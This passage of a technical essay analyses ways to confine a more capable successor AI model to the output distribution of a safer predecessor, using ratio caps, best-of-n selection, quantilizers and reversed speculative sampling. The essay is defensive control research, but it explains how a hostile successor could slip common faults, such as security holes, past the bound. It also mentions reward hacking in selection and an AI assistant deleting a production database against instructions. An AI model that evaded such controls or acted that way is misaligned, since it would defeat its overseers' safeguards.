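The proof holds however the successor chooses among the predecessor's drafts, so even a successor that wants to cause a disaster can do so only when one of the drafts is disastrous. The protection is much weaker against common faults. If the predecessor leaves a security hole in 5% of its programs, 99.4% of sets of 100 drafts include at least one program with a hole, so a hostile successor could deliver one almost every time.

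The program also has to discard everything the successor writes except the number of the draft it chooses, since no bound would apply to any comments that reached the user. If a task takes several rounds, with each chosen draft leading to a new set, the factors multiply as they do for other caps, so three rounds of ten drafts give a cap of 1,000.

*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) uses the ratio from this proof, (1 − (1 − P(y))^n) / P(y), to bound the KL divergence between best-of-n and the original model. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives a simpler bound of ln n − (n − 1)/n nats. For 100 drafts this is 3.6 nats, about one nat less than a ratio cap of 100 would allow. As with other ratio caps, the KL figure understates the protection against rare harms.

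### What a perfect chooser could achieve

A successor that always recognises a right answer succeeds whenever at least one of the predecessor's n drafts is right. Its success rate is therefore the predecessor's pass@n, or 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the chance that a single draft is right. The table shows the results for a predecessor that succeeds 1% of the time and causes some harm once in a billion attempts.

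| Drafts (n) | Success with a perfect chooser | Ceiling under a ratio cap of n | Limit on the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 10% | 1 in 100 million |
| 100 | 63% | 100% | 1 in 10 million |
| 300 | 95% | 100% | 3 in 10 million |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 100% | 1 in a million |

Best-of-n falls short of the ceiling because some sets of drafts contain several right answers and others contain none. It needs 230 drafts to succeed 90% of the time, although a cap of 90 would be enough in theory.

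Generating more drafts and choosing randomly among the best can close most of this gap. Suppose the predecessor writes 1,000 drafts, the successor selects the best ten, and a program picks one of the ten at random. This is a quantilizer that keeps the top 1%. No draft has more than a one-in-ten chance of reaching the user, so the cap is 1,000/10, or 100. A perfect chooser succeeds about 87% of the time, compared with 63% for best-of-100 under the same cap, but this method requires ten times as many drafts.

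### How checking errors limit the gain

Real checkers make mistakes, and accepting wrong answers does more damage than rejecting right ones. If the same predecessor, with p = 1%, writes 10,000 drafts, 100 are right and 9,900 are wrong. A checker that accepts 95% of right answers and 1% of wrong ones would accept 95 of the right drafts and 99 of the wrong ones, so only about 49% of accepted answers would be right. If the checker accepted just 0.1% of wrong answers, about 91% would be right.

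With either checker, more drafts make it more likely that one is accepted, but an accepted answer is no more likely to be right. With 100 drafts and the first checker, the system returns a right answer 42% of the time, a wrong one 44% of the time, and no answer 14% of the time because the checker accepts none of the drafts. With the second checker, the figures are 59%, 6% and 35%.

For 90% of accepted answers to be right, the successor's false acceptance rate as a checker can be at most about a tenth of p, the predecessor's success rate. If the predecessor succeeds once in a thousand attempts, the successor can accept only about one in ten thousand wrong answers. The successor therefore has to check more accurately on problems that are harder for the predecessor.

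Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this limit in programming. They had models write short programs until one passed a standard set of tests, then used a much more thorough set to find wrong programs that had passed. Weaker models produced more of these. For some of them, even unlimited attempts could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o. When the researchers also penalised each wrong program accepted, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and it could be zero if a wrong program did more harm than a right one did good. False acceptances are also most likely on problems that take many attempts.

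When few answers are correct, most of the answers a checker accepts can be wrong. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) gave a 30-billion-parameter judge a set of math competition proofs, few of which were correct. The judge accepted 99.9% of the correct proofs, but only 18% of the proofs it accepted were correct. With stricter instructions, it accepted 87% of the correct proofs, and 58% of the proofs it accepted were correct.

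### How well do stronger models choose?

The closest test of this arrangement comes from software. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) had two smaller Qwen models write 16 fixes for each of the 500 real software problems in SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 4.5 examined the code and wrote a checklist for each problem, and GPT-5 scored every fix against it. The system kept the highest-scoring fix for each problem, and hidden tests then checked whether it worked.

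Two other experiments used the same collection. Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, used critics to filter eight fixes written by GPT-5.4 nano, then compared the remaining fixes in pairs. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports a test in which an older model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, chose among fixes written by three newer models. The last column of the table shows each system's improvement as a share of the improvement a perfect chooser would achieve.

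| Fixes written by | Fixes per problem | Solved without choosing | Solved with choosing | Perfect chooser | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 16 | 22.6% | 40.6% | 51.4% | 63% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 16 | 39.6% | 54.2% | 65.6% | 56% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 8 | 67.0% | 76.4% | 79.0% | 78% |
| Three newer models | 3 | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% | 25% |

A stronger model choosing among the fixes can therefore help a lot, but how it checks them also matters. The system solved 37.1% of the problems when GPT-5 judged the Qwen3-32B fixes directly, without a checklist, and 33.6% when Claude wrote tests and a program ran them.

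Giving the chooser more information also helps. When Sunkaraneni and colleagues showed one chooser more of the surrounding code, its advantage over a coin toss rose from 4 to 9 percentage points, and its share of the possible gain rose from 24% to 40%. They prove that repeated votes can turn a small advantage into a reliable choice. With a nine-point advantage, 185 votes would bring the chance of a wrong majority below 5%. But the proof holds only if the votes are independent, and a model asked the same question 185 times may well repeat the same mistake.

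#### Mathematical proofs

The best models judge competition proofs about as well as people do. In Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), *The Open Proof Corpus*, the majority of five GPT-5 verdicts agreed with human graders on 90.8% of proofs. Pairs of human graders agreed with each other on 90.4%.

Dekoninck and colleagues also had o4-mini write eight proofs per problem and choose among them. Choosing by score raised the share of correct proofs from 26% to 36%, and choosing by a tournament of pairwise comparisons raised it to 47%. With scoring, extra proofs stopped helping after about five, but with the tournament they kept helping. A developer would probably do better to have the successor compare drafts than score each one separately.

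Larger models are better judges of proofs, but by less than one might expect. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) scored judges by averaging their accuracy on correct and on flawed proofs. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 87.7% and the 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 scored 76.6%. Nearly all of the difference between large and small models came from flawed proofs, which the small models accepted more often, by an average of 13.3 percentage points. In one case, a small model supplied a proof's missing step itself and then accepted the proof. False acceptances do the most damage when right answers are rare, so this is a good argument for a larger judge. However, they also raised the small Qwen model's score from 75.5% to 85.2% on one set of proofs by asking it about each proof 12 times, with varied instructions, and accepting the proof only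 if at least eight verdicts were favourable.

A larger model's advantage in checking answers can disappear when the judge has a correct solution for comparison. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) reports that the open model GPT-OSS-120B agreed with human pass-or-fail decisions on 87.5% of 200 proofs, while Claude Opus 4.7 agreed on 85.5% at about a hundred times the cost. On a larger set, Grayzel accepted a proof only if three cheap judges all passed it, and about one in seven accepted proofs was still wrong. A third of the proofs in that set were correct, so the judges together accepted about 7% of the wrong ones. At the same error rates, about nine in ten accepted proofs would have been wrong if only one proof in a hundred had been correct.

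#### Facts, logic and familiar mistakes

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) is the widest comparison, covering 37 models and nine kinds of task. Checking helped most in mathematics, logic problems and Sudoku, and least in questions of fact or specialised knowledge. A completed Sudoku is easy to check without solving the puzzle again, whereas checking a fact takes roughly the same knowledge as recalling it. A successor with more factual knowledge could still recognise a correct obscure fact in a draft, but only if the predecessor happened to produce it.

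Lu and colleagues also found that models were more likely to accept wrong answers from their own family, and that checking helped less as the two models' solutions became more alike. This is a problem for a developer whose successor model learned from much the same data as its predecessor. But best-of-n doesn't require the two models to write alike, so the model that chooses among the answers could come from another company.

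A weaker model's mistakes are easier to spot. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 rejected 68% of wrong mathematical solutions by Llama 3.1 8B, but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Qwen3-32B's wrong solutions tended to be internally consistent, while Llama's often contradicted themselves. This favours confinement as long as the predecessor is clearly weaker than the successor, but it suggests that each new generation of predecessors will be harder to check.

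On one group of fairly easy problems, using GPT-4o as a checker narrowed the gap between a 9-billion- and a 27-billion-parameter model from 10.3 percentage points to 2.5. On the hardest problems, GPT-4o helped little more than a 7-billion-parameter checker did. Zhou and colleagues found that checkers often solve the problem themselves and compare answers, so they reject right answers when their own solution is wrong. A successor that can solve the problem reliably would make this mistake much less often, at least when the answer is a single number.

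### When more drafts make the answer worse

If the successor scores drafts instead of accepting or rejecting them, choosing from more drafts can lower the quality of the winner. The draft with the highest score is either very good or badly overrated, and more drafts mean more chances of a large overestimate. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) compares this to the *winner's curse* in auctions, where the winning bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth. As selection gets stronger, true quality may rise or fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

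Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, explain when each happens. Best-of-n succeeds only if the highest-scoring right answer beats the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose both sets of scores follow bell curves. If right answers score higher on average but wrong answers' scores vary more, the best wrong answer eventually overtakes the best right one, at roughly

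n* = exp( (difference in averages)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²) ).

Suppose right answers score 1.5 points higher on average than wrong ones, and the standard deviations are 1 for right answers and 1.5 for wrong ones. The turning point then comes at about 90 drafts. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.25 instead, it comes at about 66 million. The formula leaves out how rare right answers are. When nearly all drafts are wrong, the wrong ones have many more chances of a very high score, so the turning point comes sooner.

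Yano and colleagues examined the scores that six reward models gave to 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs. Right answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more, so a wrong answer can get the top score when there are many drafts. Even where extra drafts kept helping, the failure rate fell much more slowly than it would with a perfect chooser.

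A good average record is therefore not enough reason to trust a successor to choose between drafts. *Whether or Where?* (2026) points out that the usual tests of reward models measure their accuracy over ordinary answers, while best-of-n depends on their accuracy on the few answers they score highest. The developer should test the successor on the drafts it rates highest in large sets.

Several remedies exist, with mixed results:

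- Yano and colleagues estimate the turning point from the scores alone and stop drawing drafts there. This improved accuracy on the problems where quality would otherwise have fallen.
- *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) scores answers more pessimistically, and quality then kept rising with more drafts.
- *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) offers a version that provably avoids the problem but may be too conservative in practice.
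- *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests a softer choice among 75 candidate robot actions, in which higher scores only make an action more likely. It helped modestly, and no single setting was best for both safety and completing the task.

The limit of nε still holds for any chooser, but the most useful number of drafts may be well below the largest safe number.

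### Tasks with a mechanical checker

For some tasks, a program can check the predecessor's drafts, so the successor adds little. The clearest case is a proof in a formal language such as Lean, where a proof checker accepts only valid proofs. The predecessor can keep writing proofs until one passes, and the only thing left to judge is whether the formal statement expresses the intended theorem.

However, an older model may be much worse at formal proofs than at ordinary ones. In the 2025 comparison by Dekoninck and colleagues, the best specialised prover formally solved less than 19% of a set of university competition problems, while Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote correct ordinary proofs for almost 83% of a sample from the same set. The successor could translate the predecessor's ordinary proof into Lean for the checker, and the user would still receive only the predecessor's text. The translation would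 have to be faithful, because if the successor corrected a mistake without reporting it, the flawed original would be accepted.

Test suites are less reliable than proof checkers, so a larger model has more left to check. Raghavendra and colleagues examined fixes that passed the official tests but scored badly on Claude's checklist. GPT-5 rated 54% of the checklist's objections as useful, most often because the fix missed the underlying cause or an unusual case. It rated the other 46% as redundant, too prescriptive or otherwise mistaken. A sensible arrangement would be to run the tests first and have the successor choose among the drafts that pass.

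Testing the drafts means running them, and a harmful draft can do damage before anyone selects it. The chance that at least one of n drafts does damage is also at most nε, so the guarantee holds even if every draft is run.

### Is the selection worth the cost?

In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Jermyn objects that this kind of selection achieves very little for the computation it uses. Choosing one draft out of n provides at most log₂ n bits of selection, which is about 10 bits for 1,000 drafts, and each further bit requires twice as many drafts. Jermyn expects that a developer who used the same computation to train a larger model for longer would get a more capable system.

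In this case, though, the developer already has the larger model and is looking for a safe way to use it. Ten bits can also be enough to raise a success rate of one in a thousand to 63%, if the chooser can recognise a correct answer. Checking a proposed set of prime factors takes a single multiplication, even when finding them is extremely hard. With a safe cap of 1,000, the developer could not use more than ten bits anyway, because a larger set of drafts would break the cap.

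The predecessor still has to write 1,000 drafts, and having the successor check them fails where checking an answer is about as hard as producing one. If the request is for a ten-year business strategy, one of the thousand drafts may well be excellent, but the successor may have no reliable way to tell which one.

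## Does a larger model still help by saving time and computation?

A predecessor that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts has to write about 300 drafts for a 95% chance that at least one is right. A successor that usually solves the problem at the first attempt could replace those drafts with one. A long search through the predecessor's drafts could have found the same solution, but the successor would give it to the user with much less time and computation.

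Suppose one attempt takes 1 unit of compute for the predecessor and 10 for the successor, and either model can read a draft with a fifth of the compute it needs to write one. In best-of-300, the predecessor uses 300 units to write the drafts and the successor uses 600 to read them, or 900 in total. If the successor writes the answer itself, it uses 10 units. The predecessor uses another 0.2 to read the draft, so that a program can calculate how likely the predecessor was to write the same thing. If the successor is right 95% of the time and the bound always permits its draft, the system succeeds as often as best-of-300 with a little over 1% of the compute.

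The saving is smaller when a program can check answers very cheaply. The predecessor can then stop at the first draft that passes, and with a limit of 300 drafts it writes about 95 on average. Generating the answer directly with the successor still costs about a ninth as much. But if the predecessor solves the problem half the time, it needs only two attempts on average, and the successor costs more. At these prices, the two methods cost the same when the predecessor succeeds about one time in ten.

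A developer with enough processors can have the predecessor write all 300 drafts at once, so the user may get an answer just as quickly.

### How speculative sampling works

To generate answers directly, the developer needs a rule for deciding which of the successor's drafts the system may return. *Speculative sampling* (also called speculative decoding), a common method for making language models faster, already provides most of this rule.

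The method works because a language model reads faster than it writes. It has to run once for each token it writes, but it can compute the probability of every token in an existing text in a single run. *Accelerating PayPal's Commerce Agent with Speculative Decoding* (2026) explains that writing speed usually depends on how fast the processor can fetch data from memory, which leaves much of its capacity for arithmetic idle. In ordinary use, a small *drafter* therefore writes a few tokens, and a large *target* model checks them all at once.

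Write D(y) for the probability that the drafter gives token y, and T(y) for the probability that the target gives it. *Lossless but Not Free* (2026) sets out the procedure:

1. The drafter draws a token y.
2. The program accepts y with probability min(1, T(y)/D(y)).
3. If the program rejects y, it discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement from the remainder, where each token's probability is proportional to T(y) − D(y), or zero if that is negative.

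Suppose there are two possible tokens. The drafter gives A 70% and B 30%, while the target gives A 40% and B 60%. The program accepts a drafted A four times in seven, so it outputs A 40% of the time overall. It always accepts a drafted B, which accounts for another 30%. In the remaining 30% of cases, it rejects a drafted A and outputs B instead, because B is the only token to which the target gives a higher probability than the drafter does. The final probabilities are therefore 40% for A and 60% for B, the same as the target's.

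In general, the program drafts and accepts y with probability D(y) × min(1, T(y)/D(y)), which is the smaller of D(y) and T(y). If T(y) is larger, the replacement step adds the missing T(y) − D(y). Either way, the total probability of each token y is T(y), so a bad drafter makes rejections more frequent but doesn't change the output distribution.

According to *Self-Speculation for Faster Reasoning Models* (2026), many programs take a shortcut after a rejection and draw again from the target itself, which makes the result only approximate. In the example, A would appear 52% of the time instead of 40%.

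### What it saves in ordinary use

*Speculative Speculative Decoding* (2026) shows that the average chance of accepting a drafted token equals the overlap between the drafter's and the target's distributions. In *Acceptance Dynamics Across Cognitive Domains in Speculative Decoding* (2026), a target with 7 billion parameters accepted about 54% of the tokens from a drafter with 1 billion. The rate ranged from 52% for mathematics to 57% for chat.

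*Speculative Decoding* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports higher acceptance rates on school mathematics, measured with software that companies run in production. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model accepted 75% of the tokens from a 1-billion-parameter drafter, and an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model accepted 81% from a 0.6-billion-parameter drafter. The Qwen pair gained much less speed because its drafter took about 37.5% as long per run as the target model, compared with about 12.5% for the Llama pair. With three tokens drafted at a time, these figures imply speed-ups of about 2.0 times for Llama and 1.4 times for Qwen, before other overheads.

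Busy servers gain less because they have little idle capacity. Liu and colleagues, using another kind of drafter, found that the speed-up for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fell from 1.73 times to 1.21 times as the number of requests processed together rose from 1 to 128. *Beneath the Tokens* (2026) likewise concludes that the acceptance rate alone cannot predict the speed-up, based on tests of a Gemma 4 model on a single processor.

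*When Does Better Acceptance Pay?* (Zhou, Nie and colleagues, 2026) compared several drafter designs under the same conditions and found that they made Qwen3-8B about 2.5 to 3.3 times faster. The advantages that earlier papers reported for some designs came partly from differences in training data and testing. On school mathematics, the difference in speed between the fastest and slowest of four designs fell from 4.6 times the model's normal speed to 1.5 times after the designs were retrained on shared data.

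### Reversing the roles

In a confined system, the successor would be the drafter and the predecessor the target. The ordinary rule would then be useless, because the user would get exactly what the predecessor would have written anyway. It would also be slower. If the drafter takes ten times as long per token as the target and the program accepts 75% of its tokens, drafting three at a time makes each finished token take about eleven times as long as one that the predecessor writes alone.

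The developer therefore has to loosen the test. Write S(y) for the probability that the successor gives the complete reply y, and P(y) for the predecessor's probability. With a cap of k, the procedure becomes:

1. The successor writes a complete reply y.
2. The predecessor reads it, and the program accepts it with probability min(1, k × P(y)/S(y)).
3. If the program rejects it, the predecessor writes a fresh reply, which goes to the user.

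The system drafts and accepts y with probability S(y) × min(1, k × P(y)/S(y)), which is at most k × P(y). The predecessor writes a fresh reply only after a rejection, so this adds at most P(y). Each reply is therefore at most k + 1 times as likely as under the predecessor, so a harm that the predecessor causes at rate ε happens at a rate of at most (k + 1)ε.

In the earlier example with three possible replies and a cap of 10, the successor's preferred reply would reach the user 1.06% of the time, which is 10.6 times as often as under the predecessor and just inside the limit of 11. Drawing the replacement from a suitable remainder would keep the ratio at 10 or below, but the difference between a limit of k and a limit of k + 1 hardly matters when k is 1,000.

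Setting k to 299 gives the same guarantee as best-of-300. In the cost example, the successor is right 95% of the time and the predecessor 1%. If the successor gives the right answers in the same proportions as the predecessor, each is 95 times as likely to come from the successor as from the predecessor, and the program accepts them all.

The program has to test the whole reply, because separate caps on each token would multiply together over the reply. The user therefore can't watch the answer appear, since the program may discard all of it. But testing the whole reply is much more lenient than testing each token. For the earlier pair of models that differ only in style, a whole-reply test with no extra allowance accepts about 4% of drafts that contain 100 choices of phrasing, while testing each choice separately would accept all 100 about once in five billion drafts.

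### When the two models rarely agree

A cap helps with differences of style, but not enough for long replies. In the same example, a k of 100 raises the acceptance rate for 100 choices from 4% to about 27%, and a k of 1,000 raises it to about 47%. For a reply with 400 choices, the acceptance rate with a k of 1,000 is only about one draft in 800. Nearly every request then goes to the predecessor, and the developer uses more than 11 units of computation for an answer that would have taken 1.

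Drawing more drafts doesn't solve this. Suppose every reply that the successor writes is 10,000 times as likely under the successor as under the predecessor. With a k of 300, the program accepts 3% of drafts. Vyas and colleagues prove that if the program keeps drawing drafts until it accepts one, the cap is divided by the acceptance rate. Here it would take 33 drafts on average, and the real cap would be 300/0.03, or 10,000, which doesn't restrict the successor at all. If the developer instead allows ten drafts with a k of 30 for each, the guarantee and the total chance of acceptance are about the same as for one draft with a k of 300, but the program uses up to ten times as much computation.

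Acceptance is likely to be low when the successor solves problems differently from its predecessor. *Hint Tuning* (2026) reports that a stronger model's reasoning differs from a weaker one's in notation, level of abstraction and step size. The weaker model learned more from its own solutions than from those of DeepSeek-R1, a far more capable model.

Some researchers have loosened the test so that wording matters less. In *Scaling Speculative Decoding with Lookahead Reasoning* (2025), a small judge model compares a drafted reasoning step with the target's own and accepts it if the two mean the same. This saves more time in ordinary use because the chance of accepting a whole run of tokens falls almost exponentially with its length. However, a confined system would lose its guarantee, because a harmful reply could pass whenever the judge wrongly accepted it as equivalent.

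The closest existing case of a small model screening a larger one's drafts is a training method. *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) takes several correct solutions from a large teacher model, keeps the one whose early steps the small student model rates most plausible at the points where the reasoning could branch, and trains the student on it. A developer could screen a successor's drafts in a similar way, but choosing among ten drafts would loosen the cap by up to a factor of ten. Training the successor beforehand to write in its predecessor's style avoids this loosening, because the program's test applies to whatever probabilities the trained successor has.

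### When the saving is real

Prinster and colleagues describe two ways to sample from the same capped distribution. One is to draw drafts from the new model and reject those that are too unlikely under the safe one. The other is to draw from the safe model and keep mainly the drafts that the new one favours. They recommend drafting from the safe model when the cap is tight and from the new one when it is loose. Their formulas imply that drafting from the safe model takes exactly k times as many drafts. If the new model uses ten times as much computation per draft, drafting from it therefore takes a tenth of the computation overall when k is 100, even before counting the work of reading drafts. When k is 2, it takes five times as much, although including the reading can narrow that gap.

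A bound can also save work by preventing useless attempts. Prinster and colleagues had a small model search for artificial sequences with some of the structure of biological molecules. Without a bound, the share of its proposals that broke a basic constraint rose above 80%. When they set the bound to allow a violation rate somewhat above 60%, the search did slightly better than with no bound, probably because it wasted fewer tests.

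The successor may also run faster than its size suggests. Zhou and colleagues list several recent models that come with their own drafters, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8. Exact speculative sampling uses a drafter to speed up a model without changing its output distribution, so the developer can apply it to the successor without affecting the cap. With the speedups Zhou and colleagues measured, a successor that is ten times slower than its predecessor would become only three or four times slower.

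Having the predecessor read the reply adds little time. He and colleagues found that Anchored Decoding, which consults a small model at every token, was only 1.1 times slower than the large model alone. But the ratio has to be accurate, and Liu and colleagues found that rounding errors change a model's output depending on how many requests the server handles together. An error of 0.1% per token, always in the same direction, would change the ratio for a 1,000-token reply by a factor of 2.7, so the developer should set k somewhat below the largest safe value.

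Reading is much less useful if the predecessor reasons privately before it answers. Suppose it answers "42" once in a hundred attempts, each after a long calculation. One run can't reveal that 1% probability. The developer would have to run the predecessor hundreds of times to estimate it, which is the search the successor was supposed to replace. The program could instead test the successor's reasoning and answer together as one text. That takes a single run, but the predecessor is far less likely to have written the same reasoning than to have reached the same answer.

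Vyas and colleagues had a similar problem with an image generator that builds each picture in many steps. They could not easily add up the probabilities of all the routes to one picture, so they bounded the probability of each route instead. Their filter rejected only 3.5% of pictures, and a sample of 2,000 accepted pictures contained no copies of two images the model had memorised. But the bound let each route become about 10¹⁵¹ times as likely as under the safe model, which would not protect against a rare catastrophe.

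Direct generation is therefore most promising for short outputs that show all the work. A ten-line program that the predecessor gets right once in two hundred attempts is a good candidate, especially if the successor writes code in much the same style as the predecessor. For a long report that the predecessor can already write well, the developer would do better to use the predecessor alone.

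## Does a larger model still help by making fewer mistakes?

A long task can fail because of a single mistake, even if the predecessor can do every part of it. Suppose a task has 100 steps, all of which have to be right, and the predecessor gets each one right 99% of the time. It completes the whole task 37% of the time. A successor that gets each step right 99.9% of the time completes it 90% of the time, about 2.5 times as often, so a ratio cap of 2.5 on the whole task is enough to allow the improvement.

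That is far below the cap of 900 needed to raise a one-in-a-thousand success rate to 90%. If the predecessor causes some harm once in a billion attempts, the confined system could do four million tasks under a cap of 2.5 before the total risk of that harm reached 1%. Greater reliability may therefore be the improvement a successor can offer with the lowest cap.

The confined system must still complete the task in ways the predecessor might have, and best-of-n ensures that it does. With five attempts at the whole task and a perfect chooser, the success rate is again about 90%, under a cap of 5.

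### Why long tasks use up the bound

The table shows the same two models on tasks of different lengths.

| Steps | Predecessor succeeds | Successor succeeds | Ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% | 1.1 |
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 2.5 |
| 300 | 4.9% | 74% | 15 |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% | 8,500 |
| 3,000 | 8 in 100 trillion | 5% | 600 billion |

No single step looks unusual, because each right step becomes only 0.9% more likely. But these increases multiply from step to step, as caps on single tokens do. A cap of 1,000 is enough for about 760 steps. On the 1,000-step task, the same cap limits the confined system to a success rate of about 4%, however reliable the successor is.

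Dividing the task into stages saves computation but loosens the guarantee. Suppose the predecessor writes each 100-step stage five times, and the successor picks the best version before the next stage begins. All ten stages then succeed about 34% of the time, and the predecessor writes only 5,000 steps. To reach the same success rate by choosing among complete attempts, the predecessor would have to write about 9,600 of them, or 9.6 million steps. But dividing the task raises the cap from 9,600 to 5¹⁰, or almost ten million.

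### Slips and systematic errors

These calculations treat every mistake as a random slip by a predecessor that usually does the right thing. Correcting a slip takes only a small increase in the probability of the right action, because that action was already likely. In a *systematic* error, the predecessor almost never does the right thing, perhaps because it has learned the wrong rule for using a piece of software. If it gets a particular step right 2% of the time, making that step certain means multiplying the probability of the right action by 50. The same factor would be enough to improve reliability from 99% to 99.9% on each of about 430 ordinary steps. Correcting two such systematic errors in one task takes a factor of 2,500.

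An average error rate doesn't show whether more mistakes are slips or come from steps the model always gets wrong. If each kind accounts for half of the predecessor's 1% error rate, removing every slip would raise its success rate on a 100-step task from 37% to about 61%. The other 39% of tasks would contain at least one step that the predecessor always gets wrong, so a new model confined to its behaviour would still fail them.

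Repeating a task can help tell the two apart. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports five runs of Anthropic's Sonnet on each of 87 tasks. Sonnet passed 24 tasks at least once, but only 12 every time. Its average success rate was 19.3%, and would have been 27.6% if it had always passed the tasks it sometimes passed. A cap of 5 would roughly cover this gap, since multiplying the success rate by 5 is enough even for a task passed once in five runs. Sonnet failed the other 63 tasks every time, but some of those failures may also have been slips, because five failures in a row on one task are compatible with a success rate as high as 45%.

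The possible gain also depends on which model is the predecessor. In tests on 50 tasks, Sonnet's results varied between runs on 46% of tasks, compared with 18% for another model, GPT-Sol.

Newer models do not necessarily make many fewer slips. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on two sets of tasks and found that over 24 months of releases, accuracy improved greatly but reliability only slightly. One part of its reliability score is *outcome consistency*, the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. A task scores 1 if the model always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. A model that goes from never solving a task to solving it occasionally therefore becomes less consistent, even though it has improved. Progress on this measure is slow partly because models gain new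 abilities before they can use them reliably.

Some slips are harmful in themselves. Rabanser and colleagues mention an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions not to. A confined system that avoided such slips would cause such damage less often than its predecessor, regardless of what the cap allowed.

### Experiments with longer tasks

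If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes a task of ln(s)/ln(p) steps with probability s. For s = 50%, this gives about 69 steps when p is 0.99 and 693 when p is 0.999. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that small gains in accuracy on each step can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can finish.

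Researchers tested this with a task that required almost no knowledge or planning. The prompt listed common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. Most of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. Larger models completed more turns without an error than smaller ones, even when both were nearly perfect at the start.

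The error rate also rose during the task. When Sinha and colleagues put wrong totals into the conversation history, the models made more mistakes on later turns. With a fully correct history, three models of more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect at turn 100. This favours confinement, because correcting one early mistake could prevent many later ones, and the predecessor would write the remaining steps correctly on its own. The advantage is probably smaller for a recent predecessor, since earlier mistakes did not affect Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering.

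Sinha and colleagues then measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude-4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors came at a constant rate, Claude-4 Sonnet would get a 2,176-step sum right about 33% of the time. With Claude-4 Sonnet as the predecessor, a cap of 2.5 would then allow GPT-5's 80% accuracy. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the predecessor, the cap would have to be about 46. These models come from different companies, so the figures only illustrate how much the choice of predecessor matters.

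Assuming a constant error rate may also be too optimistic for long tasks. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gave two open reasoning models shorter and longer versions of the same problem. In all four experiments, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the steps both versions shared. Much of the effect came from the longer lists of data in the prompt. A predecessor's record on short tasks can therefore overstate how well it would do the same steps in a long task.

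### Time horizons

The best-known measure of long-task ability is the *time horizon*. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, defines the 50% horizon as the length of task that a model has an even chance of completing, measured by how long a human expert takes. METR pays professionals to do most of its software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, runs each model six times per task, and fits a curve of success against human time. The horizon describes the difficulty of the task, not how long the model works on it.

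Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that time horizons on largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. At that doubling rate, a predecessor one year older would have a horizon about a tenth as long as its successor's.

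Horizons at higher success rates are much shorter. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes and its 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, according to a forum note by tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*. If the ratio were five, a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would have an 80% horizon of about 5.4 hours. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, which would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

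The exact figures are uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that errors in the human times could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, although the doubling time barely changed. Real work may also be much harder than METR's tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), horizons at an 80% success rate for work inside OpenAI and Google were 33 and 41 times shorter than estimates based on METR's data.

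#### What a horizon implies for the cap

A developer can't work out how large the cap has to be from a horizon alone. Ord (2025) suggested in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human work. The 50% horizon is then a half-life, and a task twice as long has a 25% success rate. The 80% horizon would be about a third as long as the 50% horizon, but measured 80% horizons are shorter than that, which means that success falls more gradually on long tasks than it would with a constant chance of failure.

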